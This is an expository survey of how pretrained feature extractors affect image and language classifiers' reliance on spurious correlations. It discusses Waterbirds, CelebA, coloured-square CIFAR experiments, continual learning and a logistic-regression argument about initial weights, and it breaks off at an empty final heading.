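# Pretrained feature extractors, spurious correlations, and feature selection by a classifier that learns in sequence

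## Spurious features, frozen extractors and learning in sequence

In machine learning, a spurious correlation is an association between a property of the inputs and the label that holds in the training data but fails where people later use the model. Image classifiers often rely on spurious correlations with backgrounds, textures or secondary objects. *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes networks trained to recognise pneumonia that relied on metal tokens in chest X-rays from different hospitals instead of signs of the disease. Researchers also study the problem under the names shortcuts, dataset bias and group robustness.

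A common defence against spurious features is to start from a pretrained model, a network already trained on other, usually larger, data. Its features come from data in which the misleading association may never have existed. Lesort (2022), in *Continual Feature Selection*, found that a pretrained model removed the harm from one kind of spurious feature, small coloured squares added to the training images. It did not remove another kind, features that separate the classes within one task but not across all the tasks that a model learns in sequence.

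### The extractor and the head

The classifiers in question have two parts. The feature extractor, written φ, is the network up to its last layer. It turns an input $x$, such as a photograph, into a vector of numbers $z = \varphi(x)$, the features. The head is the classifier on top, and it is usually linear: for each class $k$ it has a weight vector $w_k$ and a constant $b_k$, and it computes a score

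$$s_k = w_k \cdot z + b_k .$$

Luo, Zhao and Liu (2026), in *SAGE*, describe their image classifier as a feature extractor followed by a last linear layer that scores each class, and the class with the highest score is the prediction. Jo, Kim and Chae (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets*, divide the network at the same place because distances between the extractor's output vectors track differences in meaning better than distances between raw pixels do.

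Training on a new task can change both the extractor and the head, or it can leave the extractor frozen and change only the head. When the extractor is frozen, the features of a given picture stay the same. A linear head trained on frozen features is called a linear probe because researchers also use such heads to find out what the features contain.

A classifier of this kind may fail because the extracted vector lacks the feature that would have given the right answer, or because the head gives its weight to something else even though that feature is present.

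As a toy example, suppose that an extractor reduces every picture to two numbers, *shape* (+1 for a car, −1 for a bike) and *colour* (+1 for red, −1 for white), and that the training set holds only red cars and white bikes. The two numbers are then equal on every training picture, so a head that scores pictures by shape alone, a head that scores them by colour alone, and any weighted average of the two produce identical outputs on the training data. On a white car, with shape +1 and colour −1, the shape head predicts "car", the colour head predicts "bike", and an equal mixture gives a score of exactly zero. All these heads fit the training data equally well, so the training procedure determines which one is learned.

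Had the extractor discarded shape, no head could have told a white car from a white bike. Had it discarded colour, no head could have gone wrong over colour. Pretraining can therefore protect a classifier through what the vector contains, but where both features are in the vector, the head still has to end up with one weighting or another. Lesort calls this feature selection: which features the trained head gives weight to. (Elsewhere in statistics the phrase often names a separate preprocessing step, in which an analyst discards variables before fitting a model.)

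### Core and spurious features

Lesort gives the example of cars and bikes. In the training data, all the cars are red and all the bikes are white. Suppose that in the test data both come in any colour. Shape is then a core feature, because it predicts the label in both training and test data, while colour is a spurious feature, because it predicts the label only in the training data.

Lesort makes this more exact with a correlation $c(D, f, y)$, which measures how strongly the presence of a feature $f$ goes with the label $y$ in a dataset $D$. The feature is discriminative for class $y$ in $D$ if

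$$c(D, f, y) \gg c(D, f, y') \quad \text{for every other class } y'.$$

A core feature meets this condition in both the training set and the test set, while a spurious feature meets it only in the training set. The sign ≫ sets no threshold, so the definition does not specify how weak a correlation must become before it counts as lost.

*Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) gives another definition, based on the label. It splits the input into a core part $x^c$ and a spurious part $x^s$. Given the label, $x^c$ has the same distribution in training and test, but $x^s$ does not. Cars have the same shapes in both datasets, for example, but all of them are red in training and only some are red in test. On either definition, whether a feature is spurious depends on the pair of datasets. Colour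 would be a core feature for telling ripe tomatoes from unripe ones.

### Why this is a covariate shift

Lesort traces spurious features to a covariate shift between training and test data. *Class Prior Estimation under Covariate Shift* (2022) defines covariate shift as a setting where the distribution of the inputs, $p(x)$, may change, but the probability of each label given the input, $p(y \mid x)$, stays the same. This seems at first to conflict with the example of colour, which is spurious because its relation to the label changes.

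Here $x$ stands for the whole picture, so a photograph of a white car is labelled "car" in any dataset. The probability of "car" given only that a picture is red can change, because it is an average over all the red pictures in a dataset, and the shift changes which pictures those are. In training every red picture shows a car, so the probability is 1. If half the red pictures at test show bikes, it drops to one half, even though no picture has changed its label.

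*Robustness to Spurious Correlations via Human Annotations* (2020) gives a medical example of the same point. A model learns to predict heart disease from facts such as obesity in the general population, and is then applied to recent smokers in a rehabilitation centre. The relation between obesity and heart disease differs between the two populations, so the covariate shift assumption fails for obesity alone. If smoking is the only unmeasured variable that changed, adding it to the inputs makes the assumption hold again.

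The training data contain no white cars, so they cannot establish that $p(y \mid x)$ is stable for white cars. That stability is an assumption about how people assign labels, though it is hardly controversial for cars and bikes. The example is also an out-of-support shift, meaning that test inputs include kinds that training could not have produced. Under an in-support shift, every kind of test input could have occurred in training, and only the frequencies differ.

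Papers use different terms for shifts that involve spurious correlations, which can confuse readers. *GOOD* (2022), a benchmark for graph data, classes spurious correlations as "concept shift", its term for a change in the relation between input and label. *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (2022) uses the term "correlation shift" and requires the training and test data to share one labelling function. The two papers disagree largely over whether "input" means the whole example or one attribute of it.

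### Waterbirds and CelebA

Much of the evidence on spurious features comes from two image datasets, in the versions that Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues introduced in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019). Both were still standard tests in September 2026, when Luo and colleagues used them.

Sagawa and colleagues made the Waterbirds dataset by cutting birds out of photographs from an existing collection and pasting them onto new backgrounds of either water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). Seabirds and waterfowl are labeled "waterbird", and all other species are labeled "landbird". The bird is the core feature and the background is the spurious one. In the training set, 95% of waterbirds appear on water and 95% of landbirds appear on land.

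CelebA is a collection of photographs of celebrities' faces, used here without editing. The task is to classify whether the person has blond hair. The spurious attribute is gender, as labeled in the dataset.

In each dataset the two labels and the two values of the spurious attribute make four groups. *Mind the GAP* (2024) gives their sizes:

| Group | Training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
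| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 467 | 2,255 |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 466 | 2,255 |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 133 | 642 |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 133 | 642 |
| Woman, not blond | 71,629 | 8,535 | 9,767 |
| Man, not blond | 66,874 | 8,276 | 7,535 |
| Woman, blond | 22,880 | 2,874 | 2,480 |
| Man, blond | 1,387 | 182 | 180 |

The two spurious features differ in strength. On the Waterbirds training set, background alone predicts the correct label 95% of the time. On the CelebA training set, about 24% of the women and about 2% of the men are blond, so a model that used only gender would be most accurate if it predicted "not blond" for everyone. Gender can influence a model's prediction of hair color, but the model needs other features to identify who is blond.

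The Waterbirds and CelebA test sets also differ. Sagawa and colleagues generated the Waterbirds images themselves, so they could divide each class equally between the two backgrounds for validation and testing, and background does not predict the label in those sets. They could not generate more images of blond men for CelebA, so its test set has roughly the same skew as its training set, and gender still predicts hair colour to the same modest degree.

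This is one reason papers report worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group for which the model is least accurate, as well as average accuracy. Blond men appear in 180 of the 19,962 test images in CelebA. A model that misclassified all of them would lose less than one percentage point of average accuracy, but its worst-group accuracy would be zero.

The average needs more care on Waterbirds because it can be computed in two ways. A rule that looks only at the background is right on half of the test images, so its plain average is 50%. Sagawa and colleagues instead weight each group's accuracy by that group's share of the training set, to show how the model would do on data like the data it learned from. The same rule then scores 95%. Its worst-group accuracy is zero either way, so worst-group accuracy is safer to compare across papers.

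Jo and colleagues give a more general reason for using worst-group accuracy. The proportions of the groups in new data are usually unknown. If $a_g$ is the accuracy on group $g$ and $\beta_g$ is that group's share of the new data, overall accuracy is $\sum_g \beta_g a_g$. Worst-group accuracy, the smallest $a_g$, is a lower bound on this sum for every mixture of the groups. The bound holds only if the distribution of images within each group stays the same, and Jo and colleagues argue that a handful of training examples may represent a rare group badly.

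The measure also has practical limits. It requires annotations of the spurious attribute, so it misses cues that nobody thought to annotate. It is also noisy for small groups. With 180 blond men, for example, an accuracy of 80% has a standard error of about three percentage points.

### Learning in sequence

So far the training data has been available all at once, but in continual learning it arrives in sequence. *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi, 2024) defines continual learning as learning incrementally from a stream of data whose distribution changes over time, where new learning should add to earlier learning and not overwrite it. Experiments usually divide the stream into tasks, and the model trains on each task in turn without full access to the data from earlier tasks.

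In a domain-incremental sequence, the classes stay the same but the inputs change. Van de Ven and colleagues give the example of classifying the same objects indoors and then outdoors. In a class-incremental sequence, each task adds new classes. For example, the first task might contain pianos and guitars, and the second saxophones and violins. At the end, the model must tell all four instruments apart, although no task included both guitars and violins.

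How hard this is depends on the output layer. A "multi-head" model has one output layer per task. At test time it is given the task each picture belongs to and compares only the scores of that task's classes, so the violin's score has to beat only the saxophone's. This easier setting is called task-incremental learning. A "single-head" model has one shared output layer and isn't given the task, so the violin's score also has to beat those of the piano and the guitar. Domain-incremental learning normally uses a shared layer too, since, as *An Introduction to Lifelong Supervised Learning* (2022) points out, each class means the same thing in every task.

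The best-known difficulty of learning in sequence is catastrophic forgetting. Training on a new task tends to move the network's parameters away from the values that suited earlier tasks, and performance on those tasks collapses. According to van de Ven and colleagues, McCloskey and Cohen in 1989 and Ratcliff in 1990 were the first to demonstrate that this happens even after a little training on new data. Researchers in the 1980s had hoped that the many small parameter changes would mostly cancel out. The same network can learn both tasks when their examples are mixed, so a lack of capacity does not explain the forgetting.

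Freezing the extractor prevents forgetting there because its parameters no longer change. The head can still forget if later training changes the weights it learned for earlier classes. If those weights are also frozen after each task, later training cannot overwrite anything the model has learned. But the frozen weights may not work well for the whole sequence. For example, the presence of strings distinguishes a violin from a saxophone, but not from a guitar.

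Replay, perhaps the most widely used method in continual learning, tackles forgetting by keeping some old data in play. The model stores examples from earlier tasks in a memory buffer and trains on them together with the new data, commonly by adding the two losses:

$$\ell_{\text{total}} = \ell_{\text{current}} + \ell_{\text{replay}} .$$

Replaying stored examples approximates the mixed training under which the network could learn both tasks. It also trains the head on guitars and violins together. Replay requires storage and repeated computation, and benchmarks commonly limit the size of the buffer, so researchers also study which examples to keep.

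## Experiments in which pretrained features reduce reliance on spurious cues

### Coloured squares on CIFAR-10

Lesort built Spurious CIFAR2 by adding coloured squares to photographs, which let him control how strongly their colour correlated with the label. He started from CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, and merged the classes into two. Cars, trucks, ships, airplanes and horses became "transportation means", and birds, cats, dogs, deer and frogs became the other class. For each task he drew two colours at random, one per class, and put a 2×2-pixel square in the class's colour at a random place in the 32×32-pixel picture.

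The main experiments use a sequence of ten tasks with the same photographs and the same two classes. Only the colours of the squares change between tasks, so the sequence is domain-incremental. The test pictures have no squares. In this respect the test is milder than Waterbirds, where the background can suggest the wrong class, as with a waterbird in a forest.

Lesort also varied the share of training pictures that carry a square, and he calls this share the correlation. At 75%, a quarter of the pictures have no square, but every square still matches its picture's class, so no picture within a task contradicts the colour rule.

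On a single task, the network reached near-perfect accuracy on pictures with squares and near-chance accuracy on pictures without them. Every training picture showed a whole car or frog, but the network could fit the labels using only four coloured pixels.

At full correlation, training on a sequence of tasks did little to reduce the network's reliance on the coloured squares, even though the colours that worked in the first task are useless in the second. The network sometimes found a good solution during the sequence and then lost it. Because accuracy varied so much, Lesort reports the average of the test accuracies measured after each task instead of the final accuracy. These averages stayed below 70%, compared with 50% for guessing and 96.73% for a model trained on the same two classes without any squares.

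Lesort compared plain fine-tuning (training on each task in turn), replay with 100 stored pictures per class, and five methods from research on robust training. The robust methods expect several training environments with a different misleading cue in each, and he supplied these by replaying pictures from earlier tasks. At full correlation three of the methods beat fine-tuning and replay:

- GroupDRO concentrates training on the group or environment with the highest loss.
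- Spectral decoupling penalises large scores, so that the network keeps learning further features after the first one has fitted the data.
- IB-ERM adds to ordinary training a penalty on the information that the features carry.

Invariant risk minimisation searches for features on which a single head is optimal in every environment. It performed poorly, and adding the information penalty did not help.

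At correlations of 75% and below, the ranking of the methods reversed, and fine-tuning and replay did best. A plausible reason is that at least a quarter of the pictures then have no square, and the network can fit those only by learning about the objects. The objects are the same in every task, so even plain fine-tuning has little to forget. Poor tuning of the robust methods does not explain the reversal, because Lesort searched their settings more intensively, with about 100 runs each. Lesort adds that a stream of data with 100% correlation is probably rare.

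### Features learned on CIFAR-100

Lesort then encoded the pictures with a model pretrained on CIFAR-100, a companion dataset in the same format with 100 other classes, including buses, foxes and wolves. With this encoding, the harm from the squares almost disappeared.

Lesort's explanation is that the pretrained model's features do not respond to the square. Training on CIFAR-100 favoured features that help to tell its classes apart, such as wheels, fur and outlines, and a four-pixel patch of one colour predicted nothing there. Without features that respond to the square, the head could not learn the colour rule even when no training picture contradicts it, as with the extractor in the toy example that discards colour. Lesort inferred this explanation from the accuracy and did not measure how much information about the square remains in the features.

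He also tried dropout, which randomly sets some features to zero during training so that the network has to rely on more of them. He applied it just before the last layer at three different rates, and none brought an improvement. With dropout, the network can still use the square along with the additional features.

Lesort sets two conditions for the pretrained result. First, there must be trusted data or a trusted model compatible with the new task. CIFAR-100 meets this condition well because its vehicles and animals require much the same features as those in CIFAR-10. Second, the cue must be noise, meaning irrelevant to every class. A colour that misleads about some classes but helps to recognise others fails this condition, and an extractor that discarded it would do worse on the classes it helps to recognise.

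The background in Waterbirds does not meet this second condition for most general-purpose extractors. ImageNet, the usual pretraining dataset for image models, has classes for lakesides and seashores, so a network trained on it has had to learn to recognize water.

Lesort himself warns against using Spurious CIFAR2 as a robustness benchmark, because passing the images through a pretrained model is enough to solve it. He writes that a proper benchmark would need spurious features that are easy to learn but harder to detect or ignore than coloured squares.

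### Linear heads on Waterbirds

Mehta, Albiero and colleagues (2022), in *You Only Need a Good Embeddings Extractor to Fix Spurious Correlations*, tested frozen public models of 18 architectures on Waterbirds. Some were convolutional networks (ResNet and RegNetY), which process an image by combining information from small neighbourhoods of pixels. The others were vision transformers (ViT), which divide the image into patches and process each patch using information from all the others. The models had been pretrained on ImageNet, on SWAG (a much larger collection that uses hashtags as labels), or on SWAG and then ImageNet. Mehta and colleagues trained a linear head on each model's features for 20 epochs, minimising the average loss over the Waterbirds training set.

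Their best extractor, a ViT-H/14 pretrained on SWAG and then ImageNet, reached 90.1% worst-group accuracy. The best earlier result they cite is 89.2%, from GroupDRO, which trained a whole ResNet-50 and needed a group label for every training picture. The linear head's training set included the same 240 pictures in which the bird and background don't match, but no labels identifying them.

Mehta and colleagues still needed group labels for the validation pictures, because they chose the learning rate and weight decay by worst-group accuracy. A user who didn't know about the background could not have chosen these settings this way.

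The abstract describes the 72% baseline as "standard training from scratch", but the paper's table lists this model as a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet and then trained in full on Waterbirds. The comparison is therefore between pretrained models. The gain came from replacing the extractor, not from freezing it. The same kind of ResNet-50, when frozen, had a worst-group accuracy of 69.7%, slightly below the 72.6% of the one trained in full.

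The overall accuracies in the same table are not comparable because they mix two kinds of Waterbirds average. Mehta and colleagues computed their own figures over all test pictures, but the 97.3% listed for the fully trained ResNet-50 must be an average weighted by each group's share of the training data. That model's worst-group error rate is 27.4%, and even the smallest groups each contain 642 of the 5,794 test pictures, so errors in the worst group alone would limit a plain average to 97.0%.

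### Vision transformers trained in full

Ghosal, Ming and Li (2022), in *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Spurious Correlations?*, compared vision transformers with BiT models, a family of convolutional networks, after fine-tuning all their weights on Waterbirds. Both had been pretrained on ImageNet-21k, which has about ten times as many images as the standard ImageNet-1k. The best transformer, ViT-B/16, reached 89.3% worst-group accuracy with 86 million parameters, while the largest BiT model reached 80.5% with 211 million.

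On CelebA, the label was grey hair, and 3,208 of the 4,010 grey-haired people in the training set were men. The same two models scored 94.1% and 89.8%.

The transformers' advantage depended on the pretraining data. When pretrained on ImageNet-1k, the same transformer architecture fell to 44.6% on Waterbirds and the same BiT architecture fell to 60.3%. The two versions of the transformer also differed in data augmentation (random cropping and distortion of the training pictures), so the amount of pretraining data may not explain the whole drop.

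Low worst-group accuracy can mean that a model relied on the background or that it was bad at recognising the birds in that group. To separate the two, Ghosal and colleagues pasted each bird onto a water background and a land background, and measured how often a correct prediction stayed the same after the swap. More pretraining data made ViT-B/16 less dependent on the background. Its correct predictions stayed the same 93.9% of the time with ImageNet-21k pretraining, compared with 71.9% with the smaller ImageNet-1k.

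The same test supports the claim about architecture less strongly. The largest BiT model kept its prediction in 92.9% of cases, one percentage point below the transformer, although its worst-group accuracy was almost nine percentage points lower. Much of the transformer's lead in worst-group accuracy may therefore come from recognizing the birds better. The test used 11,788 pairs, the total number of pictures in the Waterbirds training, validation and test sets, so it probably included birds the models had trained on.

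The transformer's advantage was clearer in another experiment, in which Ghosal and colleagues showed the models landscapes without birds and checked whether the models' confidence separated these from pictures of birds. A model that has learned to identify waterbirds by the water will be confident about a lake with no bird. On a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect separation, ViT-B/16 scored 91.0 and the largest BiT model 59.0. In the corresponding test for CelebA, with pictures of bald men, the scores were close, at 88.4 and 85.3.

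### Counterexamples in language data

A few years before these image studies, Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, asked why pretraining helps. Their explanation is based on counterexamples, the training examples in which the spurious feature conflicts with the label.

One task was natural language inference, in which a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first entails the second. In MNLI, the training set of 393,000 pairs, the first sentence usually entails the second when they share most of their words, so word overlap is a spurious feature. The test set HANS includes pairs with high word overlap but no entailment. For example, "The actors who advised the manager saw the tourists" contains every word of "The manager saw the tourists" but does not entail it.

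Tu and colleagues trained several models on MNLI. BERT and RoBERTa are language models that share an architecture and learned from unlabelled text, but RoBERTa learned from about ten times as much.

| Model | Accuracy on MNLI | Accuracy on HANS |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-base without pretraining | 67.9% | 49.9% |
| BERT-base | 84.5% | 62.5% |
| BERT-large | 86.2% | 71.4% |
| RoBERTa-base | 87.4% | 74.1% |
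| RoBERTa-large | 89.1% | 77.1% |

The model without pretraining did no better than guessing on HANS. The pretrained models did better, but most of them depended on counterexamples in MNLI to do so. MNLI contains 727 pairs in which the second sentence uses only words from the first but does not follow from it. Tu and colleagues ranked the non-entailing pairs by word overlap and removed those with the most overlap. After they removed 6.4% of the training data, most of the pretrained models were close to guessing on HANS, no better than models without pretraining. Removing the same number of pairs at random did not have this effect. Since 6.4% is about 25,000 pairs, the models must also have learned from many pairs with only partial overlap.

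Pretraining barely helped on the second task, recognising paraphrases. The training set, QQP, contains 247 pairs of questions that use the same words but differ in meaning. On PAWS, a test set of such pairs, BERT-base scored 40.6% without pretraining and 36.1% with it, and the best model scored 42.6%.

Tu and colleagues suggest that PAWS counterexamples are harder to learn from than HANS ones. HANS pairs come from a handful of templates, while PAWS sentences are more complex and longer, averaging 20.7 words against 9.2. When they trained models directly on about 12,000 examples of each kind, accuracy on HANS quickly rose to 100%, but the models had difficulty reaching 90% on PAWS even with all the examples. The number of counterexamples a model needs thus depends on how subtle a difference it has to learn from them.

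### Removing the counterexamples from image data

Ghosal and colleagues repeated the removal experiment with Waterbirds. They removed a growing share of the 56 training images of waterbirds on land, until only about five remained. The smallest BiT model fell to near-chance accuracy when 90% were gone. The small transformer, ViT-S/16, declined more slowly but also did badly when few were left.

Other researchers removed the mismatched groups from the training data altogether. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022), a model trained this way on Waterbirds, which has two such groups, had a worst-group accuracy of 38.4%. *Bridging Explainability and Embeddings* (2024) reports 43.2% for ordinary training under the same condition, and 9.6% on CelebA. GroupDRO did no better, with 38.9% on Waterbirds and 8.1% on CelebA, because it gives extra weight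 to the worst group and cannot do so when that group has no examples.

Lesort's squares also had no counterexamples within a task, yet pretraining removed the harm. The CIFAR-100 features apparently retain little information about the square, so the head doesn't learn to rely on it. When features represent both the bird and the background, however, two rules fit equally well, and the head needs counterexamples to choose between them. A better extractor then helps the head learn more from a few counterexamples.

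### Size and pretraining data

The extractors that did well in these studies were often both larger and pretrained on more data. Mehta and colleagues tested enough models to examine size separately from data. Among frozen ResNets pretrained on ImageNet, worst-group accuracy rose from 61.2% with 18 layers to 69.7% with 50, then fell to 67.1% with 152. With SWAG and ImageNet pretraining combined, accuracy rose with each increase in size, from 77.8% for ViT-B/16 to 87.1% for ViT-L/16 and 90.1% for ViT-H/14.

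Ghosal and colleagues found the same interaction. With ImageNet-21k pretraining, their transformers improved from 71.7% to 89.3% as model size increased from 6 to 86 million parameters. With ImageNet-1k pretraining, all three sizes scored between 41% and 47%. In the language experiments, RoBERTa-base did better on HANS than BERT-large, which has about three times as many parameters but was pretrained on a tenth of the text.

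Holding the architecture fixed isolates the effect of the pretraining data. *An Empirical Study on Distribution Shift Robustness* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2022) reports two more such comparisons on Waterbirds, with supervised pretraining on ImageNet-1k or ImageNet-21k.

| Source | Architecture | Part trained on Waterbirds | Worst-group accuracy, ImageNet-1k | Worst-group accuracy, larger dataset |
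|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mehta and colleagues | RegNetY 16GF | Head | 64.6% | 80.8% (SWAG) |
| Mehta and colleagues | ViT-B/16 | Head | 65.3% | 74.9% (SWAG) |
| Ghosal and colleagues | ViT-B/16 | Whole network | 44.6% | 89.3% (ImageNet-21k) |
| Ghosal and colleagues | BiT R50x3 | Whole network | 60.3% | 80.5% (ImageNet-21k) |
| Liu and colleagues | ViT-B/16 | Whole network | 76.3% | 88.5% (ImageNet-21k) |
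| Liu and colleagues | ResNet-50 | Whole network | 80.7% | 82.9% (ImageNet-21k) |

Extractors pretrained on the larger dataset scored higher in every comparison, by 2 to 45 points. The margins vary partly because of how the researchers trained on Waterbirds. Liu and colleagues filled each batch with equal numbers of examples from all four groups, which requires group labels and removes the correlation between bird and background from the training batches. This raises the scores of weak extractors most, which narrows the gaps.

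Comparisons of worst-group accuracy are reliable mainly within a single paper, because the result depends on the training procedure as well as the extractor. ViT-B/16 with ImageNet-1k pretraining appears in the table three times, at 44.6%, 65.3% and 76.3%, though the pretraining recipes were not identical. For the standard baseline, ordinary training of a ResNet-50, Mehta and colleagues quote 72.6% and Liu and colleagues quote 63.7%.

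The pretraining method matters as well as the amount of data. Liu and colleagues also compared two ViT-B/16 models pretrained on the same images from ImageNet-1k. The model pretrained with MoCo, a self-supervised method that learns to match different views of the same image without class labels, had a worst-group accuracy of 84.7%, compared with 76.3% for the supervised model.

### Ordinary accuracy

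A better extractor reduces errors of every kind, so worst-group accuracy can rise even if the head relies on the background as much as before. The results of Mehta and colleagues do not rule this out. With the frozen ResNet-50, the error rate was 30.3% in the worst group and 14.9% overall. With the best ViT-H/14, the rates were 9.9% and 4.8%. Both rates fell by about two thirds, so the worst-group error rate remained about twice the overall rate.

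We would also expect a ratio of two if the background caused all the errors. Half of the Waterbirds test pictures have a mismatched background, so a head that erred only on those, and equally often in both mismatched groups, would have a worst-group error exactly twice its overall error. Other mixtures of causes could produce the same ratio, but the figures do not show that the background causes a smaller share of the best extractor's remaining mistakes.

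*On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2022) found that worst-group accuracy, measured after refitting the head on balanced data, rises with ordinary accuracy for both convolutional networks and transformers, so the link seems to be general. Some researchers therefore prefer to report effective robustness, which is how much a model's accuracy on shifted data exceeds what its ordinary accuracy would predict.

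There is evidence, however, that models with similar ordinary accuracy can differ widely on examples where the spurious cue fails. Earlier researchers had trained BERT-base on MNLI for the usual few epochs and obtained 84.0% on MNLI and 53.8% on HANS. Tu and colleagues trained it for longer and obtained 84.5% and 62.5%. The network learned the counterexamples late, as their training loss took more than 15 epochs to approach zero. Ghosal and colleagues trained ViT-S/16 on Waterbirds and found that average test accuracy stopped rising after 30 epochs, but accuracy on the mismatched groups improved until about the fiftieth. Stopping training when ordinary validation accuracy levels off is therefore too early for the rare groups.

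The background-swap test is even better evidence because it includes only predictions that were correct before the swap. This makes it hard to attribute the 22-point difference between the two versions of ViT-B/16 to general accuracy.

### Pretraining data that already contains the birds

ImageNet-1k has dozens of bird classes, including albatrosses, pelicans and goldfinches, which all occur in Waterbirds too. ImageNet-21k has many more. An extractor pretrained on either has already learned to tell many waterbirds from landbirds, in pictures whose backgrounds were not chosen to match the type of bird. Its success on Waterbirds may be weak evidence of how well it would do on a task whose classes are new to it, such as detecting a rare disease in medical scans.

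When Mehta and colleagues used SWAG models further trained on ImageNet, worst-group accuracy rose from 82.1% to 90.1% for ViT-H/14 and from 78.9% to 87.1% for ViT-L/16. ImageNet is small compared with SWAG's original training set, so the number of added images probably doesn't explain the gain of about eight points. ImageNet's precise labels, many of them for birds, are a more plausible cause, although the extra training may have improved the features in other ways.

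The MoCo result suggests otherwise, because that model learned without species labels and still beat the supervised one. However, its pretraining data included ImageNet's pictures of birds. None of the three groups (Mehta and colleagues, Ghosal and colleagues, and Liu and colleagues) pretrained an extractor on data with the birds removed, which would settle the question. The language results have less of this problem, because BERT and RoBERTa learned from plain text without entailment labels and so had not already been taught the task. They were also the models that lost their advantage without the counterexamples.

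### Work from 2025 and 2026

More recent papers use stronger extractors, but most of them test a new training method and do not rank the extractors themselves. Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, offer a theory of what makes an extractor strong. They write $z$ for the core features, a vector with $d_z$ entries, and $\xi$ for the features that determine which group a picture belongs to, such as whether its background is typical. In simplified form, the extractor's output is

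$$\varphi(x) = z \otimes [\,1;\; S^{\top}\xi\,],$$

where $S$ reduces $\xi$ to a shorter vector and ⊗ multiplies every entry of $z$ by every entry of the bracket. The 1 in the bracket preserves a clean copy of $z$. The other entries produce copies of $z$ mixed with group information.

If the bracket has $p$ entries, the head must fit $p \cdot d_z$ weights. A strong extractor has a small $p$, because it needs very few numbers to represent "cow in a pasture" or "camel in a desert" as typical. With 100 core features, a head would need 200 weights at $p = 2$ but 1,000 at $p = 10$, and fitting fewer weights takes fewer examples. This would explain why a head trained on a good extractor's features learns more from a few counterexamples. But the theory assumes that core and group features are partly separated. The accompanying experiments test other predictions by measuring how much a strong model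 improves on a weaker one that supplies its training labels.

On Waterbirds itself, *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) used a ConvNeXt extractor from CLIP, a model pretrained on pictures with captions. Worst-group accuracy was 88.9% with AFR, a method that refits the head and gives more weight to examples the original model got wrong. That is slightly below the 90.1% that Mehta and colleagues reached in 2022 with a plain linear head, though the comparison is rough because the methods differ. The paper's own method, BAP, is designed to make the representation independent of the background. It did better than AFR, and almost equally well whether the training set had 5% counterexamples or none. As with Lesort's squares, counterexamples mattered little once the method had handled the background in the features.

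Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, compared older and newer models on three datasets. On MultiNLI (also called MNLI), they treated negation words as the spurious feature because these words often accompany contradictions. DeBERTa-v3, a successor to BERT, had much higher worst-group accuracy than BERT, which they attributed to general improvements made since BERT.

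On Waterbirds, they trained all layers of a ResNet-50, extracted its features and fitted a new linear head. Whitening the features before fitting the head, so that all had unit variance and none were correlated, raised worst-group accuracy by 13.5 percentage points. Results were similar for a ViT-B/16 with self-supervised pretraining. Whitening adds no information to the features, so they already contained what the head needed to avoid the errors that whitening removed.

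## Which distribution shifts pretraining helps with

In the experiments described so far, pretraining almost removed the harm from coloured squares, raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and barely helped with paraphrases. Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry (2024), in *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You*, proposed as a rule of thumb that pretraining can help a model extrapolate to inputs unlike those in its training data, but does not correct biases in that data. It therefore helps with out-of-support shifts and hardly at all with in-support ones.

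Their example is a classifier for cats and dogs. Suppose that 90% of the cats in the training photographs are indoors, 90% of the dogs are outdoors, and the test photographs reverse these proportions. The training photographs still include some outdoor cats and indoor dogs, so the shift is in-support. If instead all the training photographs show daylight and the test photographs show night, the shift is out-of-support.

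### Why the starting weights matter only outside the training data

The argument for the rule starts from logistic regression, a linear classifier that turns the score $w \cdot x$ into a probability. With labels $y$ of +1 or −1, training minimises

$$L(w) = \sum_{(x,y)} \log\left(1 + e^{-y\, w \cdot x}\right).$$

Pretraining enters only through the weights at which training starts, $w_{\text{init}}$. Cohen-Wang and colleagues assume that the training inputs all lie in a subspace $W$, so that there are some directions in which they do not vary. They also assume that the loss has a minimum. Gradient descent with a suitable learning rate then converges to

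$$\hat{w} = w^{*} + \text{proj}_{W^{\perp}}\, w_{\text{init}} .$$

The part $w^{*}$ lies in $W$ and depends only on the training data. The other part is the component of the starting weights orthogonal to $W$, which training does not change.

The proof uses two facts. First, the gradient of the loss is a weighted sum of training inputs, so every update lies in $W$ and cannot change any component orthogonal to $W$. Second, the loss is strictly convex within $W$, so it has a single lowest point there, and gradient descent reaches that point from any starting point.

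For example, suppose that the training inputs are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and that the label agrees with the sign of the first number 75% of the time. The best first weight is the one that gives this probability:

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-w_1}} = 0.75, \qquad w_1 = \ln 3 \approx 1.10 .$$

The first weight ends at 1.10 whatever its starting value. The second number of every training input is zero, so the second weight keeps its starting value, say +2 in one model and −2 in another. The two models agree on every input whose second number is zero. But on the new input (−1, 1), their scores are −1.10 + 2 = 0.90 and −1.10 − 2 = −3.10. They therefore predict opposite classes, and good pretraining would have given the second weight the right sign.

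The same reasoning applies to the red cars and white bikes. With shape and colour as the two numbers, the training inputs are (1, 1) and (−1, −1), so every update changes both weights by the same amount. The score of a white car, (1, −1), is the shape weight minus the colour weight, so training never changes it. A model that starts with more weight on shape will therefore classify the white car correctly however long it trains. Once the training set contains even a few white cars, the inputs vary in both directions, and training changes the difference between the weights too.

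The theorem simplifies what happens in a network. If the labels always agreed with the first number, $w_1$ would grow without limit and the loss would have no minimum. The subspace $W$ is also only a rough approximation of the support. The input (5, 0) is unlike any training input, but it lies in $W$, so the training data determine its score. Cohen-Wang and colleagues use the theorem for intuition and test the rule on real networks.

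### Measuring effective robustness

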